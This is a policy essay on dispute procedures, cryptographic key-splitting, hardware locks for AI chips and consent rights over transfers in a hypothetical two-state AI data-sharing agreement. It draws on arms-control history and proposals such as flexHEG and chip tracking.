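### Two commissions that could not decide

The United States and the Soviet Union began with a more modest arrangement, the Standing Consultative Commission, which could discuss an accusation but had no power to rule on it. CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) traces it to 1969, when negotiators in the first arms limitation talks expected problems to arise under any agreement they reached. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, created the Commission. A paper in the Ford Presidential Library lists questions about compliance among its tasks. The two delegations met in private, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

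Privacy helped when the two sides were willing to explain themselves. In 1973 US intelligence noticed extra underground silos at Soviet missile sites. Silos built for missiles would have broken the limit on launchers. The Soviet delegation said these were control posts for launching missiles kept elsewhere. The Americans kept watching, came to believe the explanation and closed the case in 1977. This account comes from a State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1979) published with the testimony of two American commissioners. The settlement depended on American intelligence as well as the talks, since the US was unlikely to take the Soviet explanation on trust.

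Later arms control bodies settled smaller questions in a similar way. A record published by the US Defense Department shows that the US considered one issue resolved after a statement that a structure could neither store nor launch a submarine's missiles.

The Commission had less success with a large radar that American satellites found near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide missile defences. The Soviet Union said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* lists the radar among the matters to raise at the Commission's 29th session. At the treaty's five-year review in 1988, the US was still demanding that the Soviet Union dismantle it, according to instructions printed in the State Department's *Foreign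 Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

Both sides had known for years where the radar was and which way it pointed. More technical talks would not have helped, because Soviet leaders first had to be willing to admit the breach. The public quarrel may have made that harder. Everard observes in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration* that Washington played down the Commission between 1981 and 1985, and that press allegations of Soviet cheating further limited useful discussion there.

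### The meeting in Cairo

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission of the same kind. It normally met at least twice a year, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Statement on the Postponement of the Meeting*, but the pandemic interrupted its work. The first meeting since 2021 was due to begin in Cairo on November 29, 2022, with the resumption of inspections on the agenda.

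Russia postponed the New START meeting the day before it was due to begin. Lee reports in *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks* that Russia gave the US no reason. Bugos (2022) adds in *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* that a Russian deputy foreign minister then attributed the decision to technical concerns. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia later refused to set a new date because of American rhetoric and actions over the war in Ukraine. In January 2023 the US reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance with New START, citing the blocked inspections. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

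The commission stopped working just when the two countries had a serious dispute for it to handle. Any body that needs both parties to attend has this weakness. An agreement can reduce it by sending a case to the next step when one party does not attend, so that a party gains nothing by staying away.

### Inspections that nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The Convention's Executive Council can stop this "challenge inspection" only if three quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.

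The Council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not vote. If both have seats, 39 voting members remain, and any nine of them can let the inspection go ahead by not voting. This makes it hard for a state to protect a guilty ally.

Despite this strong right, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. They might well find nothing even at a site that is being used for violations, because up to 108 hours can pass between their arrival in the country and their entry to the site, and the host may cover equipment that it says is unrelated. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and it risks a retaliatory request to inspect its own laboratories.

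States also have gentler options, such as asking for clarification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention that gives a member ten days to answer such a request. In October 2021, 45 members used this rule to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia responded with questions of its own.

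The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some states from cheating, which could be part of why no state has requested one. But nobody requested one even after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 without declaring its whole chemical weapons programme.

A and B could make visits routine so that a visit would not imply an accusation. If each State had to make one unannounced visit a year, neither would need to give a reason for it.

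### Vetoes in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), borrows the challenge inspection but requires the consensus of its own Executive Council, so either the United States or China can block an inspection. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, although lists agreed in advance should make it harder to reject all of them.

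The rest of the dispute procedure is fast. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the dispute, the complainant can turn to the Council, which can demand more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips, and military strikes.

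If the United States suspected a secret training run in China, China could veto the inspection. It could presumably also veto a finding of violation, since the Council takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. But the draft lets any party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without asking the Council first. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the United States could then veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. For a dispute between the two leading powers, the draft therefore provides for a week of questions, then sanctions and other pressure, and then force if those fail.

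This is a serious flaw in a treaty meant to reduce the danger of conflict, though other parts of the draft soften it. Both countries would have inspectors at declared sites and would receive all the data the technical body collects, so many suspicions would never reach the Council. The veto would do the most damage when the suspected site is undeclared. The draft also says that Protective Actions should be a last resort and that its short deadlines are meant to let states wait for a ruling before they act.

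The head of the technical body can immediately tighten the limit on training computation if delay would be dangerous, but this emergency limit lapses after 30 days unless every Council member lets it continue. A single veto therefore restores the looser limit, whereas under snapback, deadlock brings back the restriction.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a similar text without the vetoes. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and approves inspections by majority, so eight members could send inspectors to China or the United States over that country's objection. This would make the procedure much more useful in a dispute between the two countries, but also make both less likely to sign.

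A compromise adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention would let an inspection go ahead at either country's request unless both agreed to cancel it. Neither country could then veto an inspection to protect itself or have to obey a majority of other states. MIRI's draft already caps inspections at 20 per country per year, which would limit harassment.

### A panel to recognise AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft chose an expert panel to resolve a dispute they expected to have over whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the companies' earlier contracts, Microsoft stood to lose some rights once OpenAI had built AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, although OpenAI stood to gain from the decision.

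In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. In the announcement, the companies did not name the experts or explain how they would test the claim.

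The companies changed the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of what its technology achieves, which removes the main financial reason to ask a panel whether OpenAI has reached AGI. OpenAI had not declared AGI before the change, so the panel never had a declaration to review.

An outside panel was fairer than letting OpenAI decide alone, but it would have had to judge a claim whose terms specialists interpret very differently. A date is much easier to apply than such a claim. A panel is better suited to the questions A and B might give it, because experts can test them. For example, they can try to recover a patient's record from a model.

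### Can arbitrators settle a dispute about values?

The case for arbitration is that arbitrators can accept each side's values and still check whether it kept its promises. In 2014 the World Trade Organization's judges considered a European Union ban on seal products, which Canada and Norway had challenged and the EU defended on moral grounds. The judges accepted that concern for the welfare of seals could justify a ban, but found that the EU had applied its exceptions unfairly. The EU kept the ban and changed the exceptions. Arbitrators could likewise accept A's objection to military medicine and check whether A lets its own army hospitals use a similar model.

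The opposing argument is that a dispute over what a word means can be the moral dispute itself. If three arbitrators decide that treating soldiers is not "military use", they have rejected A's view of war and medicine, whatever they call their reasoning. A's parliament never gave them that power. A state that expects such a ruling may refuse to sign, or may choose an arbitrator who sympathises with its view over one who is more skilled.

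The losing side may also disobey the ruling. In 1998 the EU lost a case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, because it had not based the ban on a proper assessment of the risks. It kept the ban anyway. The United States responded with extra duties on about $117 million of European goods a year, and a decade later the two sides agreed on a larger European quota for hormone-free beef.

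The ruling did not change European policy, which opponents of arbitration can cite as a failure. But it let the EU keep a rule it cared about with limited consequences, and the two sides later reached an agreement. That would be a tolerable result for A and B.

Arbitrators can decide what the States promised and whether they kept those promises, if the text is clear enough. They should not decide which uses are morally acceptable. They also should not be able to order the delivery of weights or patient records, because no later ruling could undo a mistaken delivery.

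### The clause for A and B

The experts should report before the ministers meet, so that the ministers do not spend their time arguing about facts the experts could check. Reporting first also gives the States an answer on the facts by working day 30, before a renewed hold runs out on day 40.

In the dispute over army doctors, the case could go as follows if each step took its full time.

| Working day | What happens |
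|---|---|
| 0 | A has blocked the new version of the model. B gives notice of a dispute. |
| 5 | The reviewers agree that the hospital treats about 300 soldiers a year. They disagree about whether army doctors can use the model. |
| 15 | The two States' commissioners reach no agreement. A's commissioner missed the last meeting, but the case moves on. |
| 30 | The experts find that no army doctor has an account, but that anyone on the ward can use a shared terminal. B removes it. |
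| 40 | The ministers still disagree about whether the model may help to treat soldiers. B asks for arbitration. |
| 70 | The arbitrators find that A lets its own army hospitals use a comparable model, so Clause 3 rules out its objection. |
| 80 | A keeps the block anyway. B withholds the next year of patient histories. |

After 16 weeks, A still has its principle and B still has its records. Either party can end the standoff by offering a package under Clause 2.

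> **Clause 6. Disputes** (1) Either State may dispute a block, a hold or an alleged breach by written notice. A blocked item stays where it is during the dispute. (2) The reviewers have 5 working days to list the facts they agree on. Two commissioners, one from each State, then have 10 working days to seek a settlement in private. (3) Three experts then have 15 working days to decide any disputed facts, and both States must accept their findings. (4) The dispute then goes to ministers for 10 working days. Only the States may decide whether a use is morally acceptable. (5) Either State may then ask three arbitrators to rule, within 30 working days, on what this agreement means and whether a State has kept to it. (6) The States choose the chair of each panel and a substitute when they sign this agreement. Each State names one further member of each panel within 5 working days of a notice. If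 a State does not, the chair names that member. A missed meeting does not extend a deadline. (7) If the arbitrators find a block unjustified, the State that imposed it has 10 working days to lift it. The arbitrators may not order a delivery that the sender cannot take back. While the block remains, the other State may withhold comparable deliveries of its own, but it may not use or pass on a covered item in a way this agreement forbids. (8) A dispute does not extend a hold beyond the limits in Clause 4. (9) Each State must make one unannounced visit a year to a place where the other uses a covered item, and may make one more during a dispute. Only both States together may cancel a visit.

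## Technical locks that enforce a stop

Under Clause 6, State A may keep the new version of the biology model blocked even after arbitrators rule against it, but an employee of the laboratory could still send the file. Every stop in the agreement so far works only if the people who hold the weights and the patient records obey it. A technical lock reduces this dependence by making the item unusable until both States have acted.

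### Two keys for one missile

Britain and the United States first relied on promises. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) notes that the atomic bombings of Japan in 1945 needed British approval under the Quebec Agreement, but the bombs would have worked without it. From 1958 the two countries used the equipment itself to enforce consent. The US stationed 60 Thor nuclear missiles in Britain, where Royal Air Force crews operated them until 1963. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so a nuclear strike with these missiles required both. Orders reached the two officers through separate chains of command.

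The British veto was the stronger of the two. Only one American took part in a launch, so the Americans could hardly have fired a missile without the British crew around them. The American key was a less certain check on the British. The Thors never had permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyhole, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force then began correcting the fault in every missile. Another British officer remembered looking for ways around the two keys as "a game we all played", although Twigge and Scott found no suggestion that any crew meant to use one.

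The two governments had also given up a stronger lock, their original plan to store the warheads away from the missiles. That would have left 24 to 57 hours between an order and a missile ready to fire. But British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the governments decided to keep the warheads fitted, which cut the delay to 15 minutes. US Secretary of State Christian Herter had been warned that America could hardly claim exclusive custody of a warhead on another country's missile when its only real control was one of the firing keys.

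A and B would have the same problem, because whoever houses a locked machine has the best chance of defeating the lock. The biology model would be in B and the clinical dataset in A, so each State would at least rely on a lock in the other's territory.

### Splitting a key

The sender of a file can encrypt it and divide the decryption key among several holders. Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The sender draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7 and gives each holder one point on it. Two holders with the points (1, 10) and (3, 16) can draw the line and find the 7. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three holders, the sender uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

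But whoever combines the points has the whole key and can keep it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder do part of the decryption with its own share, so nobody ever assembles the key. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) describe it as a scheme in which *t* of *k* parties can decrypt together but any *t* − 1 learn nothing about the content. They also point out that researchers still define its security in different ways, a pressing problem now that the US standards agency NIST is working on standards for such methods.

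Splitting the key protects an item only until the holders unlock it. Once the weights are readable on an ordinary computer at the health agency, A's share of the key no longer gives it a veto. To keep its veto after delivery, A needs a machine that keeps the weights from being copied out and regularly requires fresh signatures.

### How many signatures make a veto

Under k-of-n approval, an act needs at least *k* of *n* signatures. If a party that controls *m* signatures refuses to sign, the others can supply *n* − *m*. The party blocks the act only if *n* − *m* is less than *k*, so *m* must be at least *n* − *k* + 1. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as *n* − *k*, which is one too low. For example, if an act needs three of five signatures, a party with two can't block it, because the others still have three. The party would need three to block. When everyone must sign, *k* equals *n*, and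 one signature is enough to block.

A rule that gives every key holder a veto also blocks a transfer whenever one of them is ill or has lost a key. Suppose each holder is available on 95% of days, independently of the others. If two holders are both required, a transfer is possible on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of days. If any two of three holders are enough, it is possible on 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 99.3%, of days. Over 250 working days, the two-of-two rule would block transfers on about 24 days and the two-of-three rule on about 2. But no single holder has a veto under the two-of-three rule. If a neutral country held the third key, A and that country could release B's patient records over B's objection.

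| Signatures needed | Who can block alone | Days on which the parties can act |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | Either holder | 90.3% |
| All of three | Any holder | 85.7% |
| Any two of three | Nobody | 99.3% |
| One from each State, with two holders per State | Either State, if both its holders refuse | 99.5% |

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design such systems, ran into this problem in 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key to its online election, and all three parts were needed to count the votes. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, permanently lost his part, and the association had to hold the election again. It now requires two of the three parts. Heise's *WTF* calls this a slight weakening of security, which is fair, since two trustees can now collude to read the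 votes.

A and B can avoid that trade-off by using the arrangement in the last row of the table, in which each State keeps its veto and gives a spare key to a second official. The 99.5% chance is probably optimistic, because a cyberattack or a public holiday could put both of a State's holders out of reach at once. The spare also increases the risk of theft, since a thief could steal a key from either official.

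Some governments prefer not to use a lock. According to Gower, British nuclear submarines carry no permissive action links because a captain may have to act after an attack has destroyed the government in London.

### Chips that run only under joint rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lock for AI chips called flexHEG. It puts the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that everything going in or out must pass through. This processor can encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other devices can read them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also be designed to destroy the chip.

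Such a device appeals to A and B because the agency could run the biology model on its own premises without being able to copy or alter it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could even give a state guaranteed access that the developer can't revoke, which would protect B's hospitals from suddenly losing the model.

The same processor can enforce rules on what the chip does, such as a limit on training runs. Aarne and Petrie work out how several states could control those rules together. Each device holds the public keys of a group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the old one. If nobody extends it, the device shuts down or falls back on a restrictive "baseline" that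 still permits small computations.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the EU, and the current rules expire on March 31. In February the EU proposes a lower limit on training runs. If all three sign, the chips install the new limit. If China refuses, any two approvers can extend the old limit to the end of June. If only one will sign an extension, every chip drops to the baseline on April 1.

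### How expiry turns a veto into a shutdown

If the rules installed on chips had no expiry date, owners could decline to install new rules they disliked. A state could also wait until its rivals had installed a new limit and then go on breaking it alone. Expiry prevents both, but it makes a veto much more powerful, because refusing to approve new rules can then stop every chip instead of just keeping the old rules in force. The approver can demand almost anything in return for a signature. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips. It could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign, and keep using its own.

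Expiry also helps the most cautious approver, which can let permissive rules expire even if another approver vetoes stricter ones.

The main remedy is to let a smaller group of approvers extend the old rules, but the risks depend on the group's size. If one approver can extend them alone, it can publicly sign a strict new version while secretly extending the old one for some of its own data centres. If an extension takes two of three signatures, any two approvers can threaten the third with a shutdown.

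Aarne and Petrie suggest two further safeguards against secret extensions. Chips could report which version they are running, but a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a hidden site. The approvers could also keep their signing keys inside guarantee processors that number each signature and reject conflicting versions. Nobody has yet worked out that design in detail.

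A majority rule does not help A and B, because a majority of two States is both of them. Either one State can extend the rules alone, or each can let them lapse by refusing to extend them.

Aarne and Petrie also make a case for accepting the power to halt everything. Because advanced AI development could affect all of humanity, perhaps fatally, they see some justice in requiring every major party's continuing consent. They think the shutdown would work best if it applied only to chips used for research, while chips that run finished models in critical systems kept working under the baseline.

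The argument is strongest for a training run that might endanger everyone, and much weaker for a hospital. It also depends heavily on the baseline, which they expect to be very hard to build into early devices. Even with the baseline, they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

A lock strengthens a veto but not the limits on it, because it enforces a refusal without checking the reason. Clause 3 forbids B to withhold a signature over fishing rights, but if B did so anyway, the machine would still stop, and it would stand idle for weeks while A went through the dispute procedure. A and B can reduce this risk with a baseline of their own, which would be easier to build than one for a general-purpose chip. A machine that runs one model needs only to keep serving its existing accounts, whereas a general-purpose chip would have to distinguish research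 from ordinary use.

### Who would trust the lock

B would have good reason to distrust a lock that A had designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification and put both processors in every device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a hidden flaw in its own processor unless the other processor had the same flaw. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

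Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If someone has tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors examine one in every 1,000 produced, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one that was altered. This helps against a plan to break training limits, which would take many compromised chips. It does little against theft, because a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

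### What exists in 2026

None of these locks is ready for a treaty. In a review of 20 hardware mechanisms published in April 2026, Ansari puts joint cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". It has no prototype, and open questions include how to manage the keys and what should happen when a signatory doesn't answer. FlexHEG devices and off-switches are one category higher, among ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

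An off-switch built into an AI chip appears to need only a small share of its transistors. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny circuits through a chip, each of which stops working unless it receives a fresh signed licence. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 of these circuits would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the total on an Nvidia H100. The paper adds that engineers could extend the design to require approval from several parties.

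Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop the new chips and another 4 years before enough of them are in use. If chipmakers started at the beginning of 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

Political opposition may cause further delay. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one government switch off their chips remotely. Proposals to share that power exist only in outline.

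Governments and companies are making faster progress on locating chips. The US Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that banned users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In March 2026, the US semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing (relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

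On November 30 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool, which already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A few days later, congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has not yet passed the package.

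Tracking would tell the government where a diverted chip was but would not let it disable the chip, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026) points out. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill of that name, quotes a passage ruling out any requirement for a kill switch. The bill would nevertheless order a study of whether chips need further mechanisms, and Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that these could include a kill switch. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect. One government would still make the decision, so this would resemble unilateral licensing more than a mutual veto.

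A and B can start sooner because they need to lock only two items, not the world's supply of chips. Confidential computing already works on single H100 chips, and a specialised biology model may well fit on one. Existing chips may not keep out B's army, so A and B could meanwhile use the 1958 method and keep the computer in a room with two locks. Hospitals would have to bring their records to that room, which would be slow but possible with existing equipment.

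No lock of any kind affects copies that somebody has already made, or the knowledge in people's heads.

### The clause for A and B

The keyholders should carry out the decisions that the two offices make under the earlier clauses. If they could use their own judgement, A and B would in effect have created as many as four more vetoes. The States also need a rule for lost keys, so that an accidental loss isn't treated as a refusal and a State can't disguise a refusal by claiming to have lost a key.

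> **Clause 7. Custody of keys** (1) The sender must encrypt a covered item before delivering it. The recipient may use the item only inside machines that both States have inspected, and no readable copy may leave them. (2) Unlocking an item takes one key from each State. Each State gives one key to its office and a spare to an official in another building. (3) No key holder may use a key until both States have approved the delivery. Each State's key holders must then ensure that one of them does so within one working day. (4) The machines need a new permit, signed by both States, every 60 working days. A State may withhold its signature only on a ground in Clause 3, stated in writing, or during a hold under Clause 1. (5) If a permit lapses, the model continues to serve its existing accounts, except any that the experts under Clause 6 have found in breach. The laboratory may finish a training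 run that both States have approved. Nobody may add accounts, make copies or start new training. (6) A State that loses a key must tell the other within one working day and replace it within ten. (7) Each machine must erase its keys if anyone opens it. The State where the machine stands must report this at once, and the other State may place a hold as if an event in Clause 1 had happened. (8) Until both States have approved such machines, the recipient must keep the item on a computer with no outside connection, in a room with two locks. An overseer from each State holds the key to one of them.

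## Onward transfer, reversal and withdrawal

Clause 7 controls how a recipient uses an item, but A and B still have to settle what happens if one of them wants to pass the item to a third country or leave the agreement.

A veto loses much, but not all, of its force once the item is delivered. The supplier can keep a consent right, which lets it approve what the recipient later does with the item, including any onward transfer. It can also withhold whatever it hasn't yet delivered or, if it has some power over the recipient, demand the item back. Governments have tried these methods with atomic secrets, reactor fuel, ammunition and intelligence, and in 2026 China forced the reversal of a completed AI purchase.

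### The Quebec Agreement

British scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Britain shared their findings with the United States. By late 1942 the American project was well ahead, and President Roosevelt restricted what his officials could tell the British. Churchill spent months getting the exchange restored, and the two leaders signed a secret agreement in Quebec on August 19, 1943.

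The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, committed the United States and Britain never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent, and not to give third parties information about it "except by mutual consent". Churchill also gave up postwar commercial benefits beyond what the US president considered fair. Both countries therefore had a veto over use and onward transfer, but only the United States gained influence over the other's nuclear industry.

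A Combined Policy Committee in Washington ran the arrangement. It had three American members, two British and one Canadian, and it agreed on the work programme, allocated scarce materials and settled questions about what the agreement meant. Its members answered to their governments, so it could not resolve a serious disagreement between them. Scientists working on the same research could exchange everything, but the committee had to approve special arrangements for sharing information about large plants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, used such gaps to keep information from the British.

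The veto over onward transfer worked at least once. In 1944 the Americans learned of a secret British deal with the physicist Hans von Halban. Britain had promised to pass atomic knowledge to France after the war in exchange for free use of French reactor patents. The United States and Canada objected, and Britain broke its promise to France.

The veto over use came up only for Japan. On April 30, 1945, the British military representative on the committee told London that the Americans would soon need Britain's view. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) describes minor discussion between Churchill and the minister responsible for atomic work about the proper form of consent. Churchill initialled the approval on July 1, and the committee recorded it three days later.

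### How the two governments dropped it

The agreement had no end date, no notice period and no rule about what would happen to shared information if a party left. In November 1945 negotiators drafted a looser arrangement in which the two countries would consult each other before using the bomb but would not need each other's consent. The governments never completed it. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred Americans from giving restricted atomic information to any foreign country. Some British scientists could no longer read papers they had written days earlier. According to the National Security Archive, the Act also prevented the United States from sharing responsibility for decisions on using nuclear weapons.

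Members of Congress learned of the British veto in May 1947 and wanted it removed. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, written that November, records that the State Department wanted to scrap the consent clause and have Britain ship most of its 3,250 tons of uranium to Canada. Senator Arthur Vandenberg warned that if the talks failed, he would propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain.

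On January 7, 1948, the United States, Britain and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with an understanding that allowed only limited exchanges of technical information. The change ended Britain's veto over the bomb and the United States' say over British industry. The committee continued, and the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) show that it met again that July.

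### Why it failed

Secrecy helped weaken the agreement. The International Churchill Society (2013) points out that a Soviet agent reported the terms to Moscow 16 days after the signing, but Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947. When Congress passed the 1946 Act, most of its members could not have known that it conflicted with a promise to Britain. In a separate paper of September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war until both governments ended it. This amounted to a mutual veto over withdrawal, but the American copy went missing. Someone had filed it among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently thinking that "tube alloys", the project's code name, referred to naval guns or boilers.

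Openness might not have saved the agreement, though, because Congress would probably have refused to give Britain a veto over American weapons.

Unequal need explains more than the law does. The United States had already cut Britain off from its atomic research in the winter of 1942–43, when no law required it, because its leading science officials had decided they could finish without British help. They relented partly because a few British scientists turned out to be useful. After the war, the Americans had the bomb and Britain had already handed over most of what it knew, but Britain still had some uranium it could withhold.

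A and B could end up in the same position. Suppose that passing the biology model to the army institute is worth 10 to B, and each further year of updates is worth 3. If B has an 80% chance of being caught and would then lose all later updates, its expected loss from cheating is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for each year left in the exchange. With five years left, that comes to 12, which is more than B would gain, but with four years left it is only 9.6, so B would do better by cheating. These numbers are invented, but any threat to stop future deliveries weakens in this way as the end approaches, and once a party gives notice of withdrawal, everyone knows when the end will come.

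### Consent rights over reactor fuel

The United States attaches more durable conditions to its civil nuclear exports. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it must have an agreement with a country before American companies can sell reactors or fuel there, and since 1978 the law has prescribed most of the terms. The buyer needs American consent to send the fuel to another country, enrich it, or reprocess it (extract plutonium and uranium from spent fuel). The same conditions apply to plutonium that an American-supplied reactor produces from uranium bought elsewhere. If a country without nuclear weapons tests one, or ends its inspection agreement, the United States can demand its material and equipment back.

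These duties generally last as long as the buyer holds the material, even after the agreement ends. This needs to be explicit in the agreement. When an older US agreement with India expired in 1993, the two governments disagreed over whether India still needed US consent to reprocess the spent fuel at its Tarapur power station.

Asking permission for every shipment is slow, so the United States sometimes gives advance consent to a whole programme. A 1988 agreement let Japan reprocess nuclear fuel at listed plants for decades without asking each time. Japan's reactors then used much less plutonium than planners had expected, and the country now owns roughly 45 tonnes, mostly stored in Britain and France. A supplier that gives advance consent has to predict what the recipient will need many years later.

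South Korea has long wanted similar treatment. It argued that its spent-fuel pools were filling up, that it depended on foreign companies for enrichment, and that Japan already had what South Korea was asking for. American officials worried about spreading technology that can also make bomb material, especially next to North Korea. The agreement the two countries signed in 2015 permitted some early research steps in reprocessing and set up a joint commission that could consider enrichment below 20%, but it did not give South Korea the general advance consent it wanted. In November 2025 the United States changed direction and said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to the agreement and US law, but it did not yet give consent.

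A and B can adopt two features of these agreements: consent rights that cover whatever the recipient makes from the item, and duties that last as long as the item does. They can't verify compliance in the same way. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

### Swiss ammunition for Ukraine

Countries that sell weapons often require buyers to get their consent before passing the weapons on. In 2022 Germany asked Switzerland for permission to send Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard, a tank with anti-aircraft guns. Switzerland refused more than once. Swiss law forbade arms exports to a country at war, and the government argued that allowing a re-export would also conflict with Swiss neutrality. It also turned down a Danish request to send Ukraine 22 armoured vehicles.

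Germany complied with the Swiss refusal, although Switzerland had no technical means of stopping the transfer and Ukraine needed the ammunition badly. A re-export consent requirement can evidently hold between friendly governments that expect to keep trading. But the refusal did not keep Gepard ammunition from Ukraine for long. In February 2023 Germany ordered 300,000 rounds from Rheinmetall, which set up a new production line in Germany and delivered the first rounds that September.

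Swiss manufacturers warned that European armies would stop buying from them. Swiss arms exports fell by 27% in 2023, though partly because a large delivery to Qatar the year before was not repeated. In December 2025 the Swiss parliament approved a change to the law that would normally let a group of mostly Western countries pass on Swiss weapons without asking, although the government could still require its consent in some cases. Opponents announced a campaign for a referendum.

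For a neutral state, the original rule partly worked, since no Swiss rounds reached Ukraine through Germany. Whether that was worth the lost trust depends on how much a state values keeping its own products out of a war it cannot stop. A might likewise value keeping the biology model out of military use, even if B's army could get a comparable model elsewhere.

### Intelligence and its originator

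Intelligence services have a similar rule for information. A service that receives a secret may use it within agreed limits, but may not pass it to anyone else without the consent of the originator, the service that supplied it. The rule lets a service share a secret without trusting every other service its partner works with. It can also keep information from the recipient's oversight bodies, as the European Ombudsman found when the US refused to let it read Europol's audit report.

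Courts don't always accept the originator's veto. In 2010 an English appeal court ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs about how American officials had treated Binyam Mohamed, a British resident who had been held at Guantánamo Bay. The information had come from US intelligence, and the US government objected to its release. The judges gave weight to similar findings that an American court had already made public. Three years later, the British Parliament restricted courts' power to order such disclosures.

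An originator's most practical response to a breach is to stop sharing. After the Manchester bombing of May 2017, American media published investigation details that British police had shared in confidence. The police stopped sharing information about the attack with the United States, then resumed within about a day, after receiving assurances. Because the suspension covered only one investigation, it was probably easier for both sides to end.

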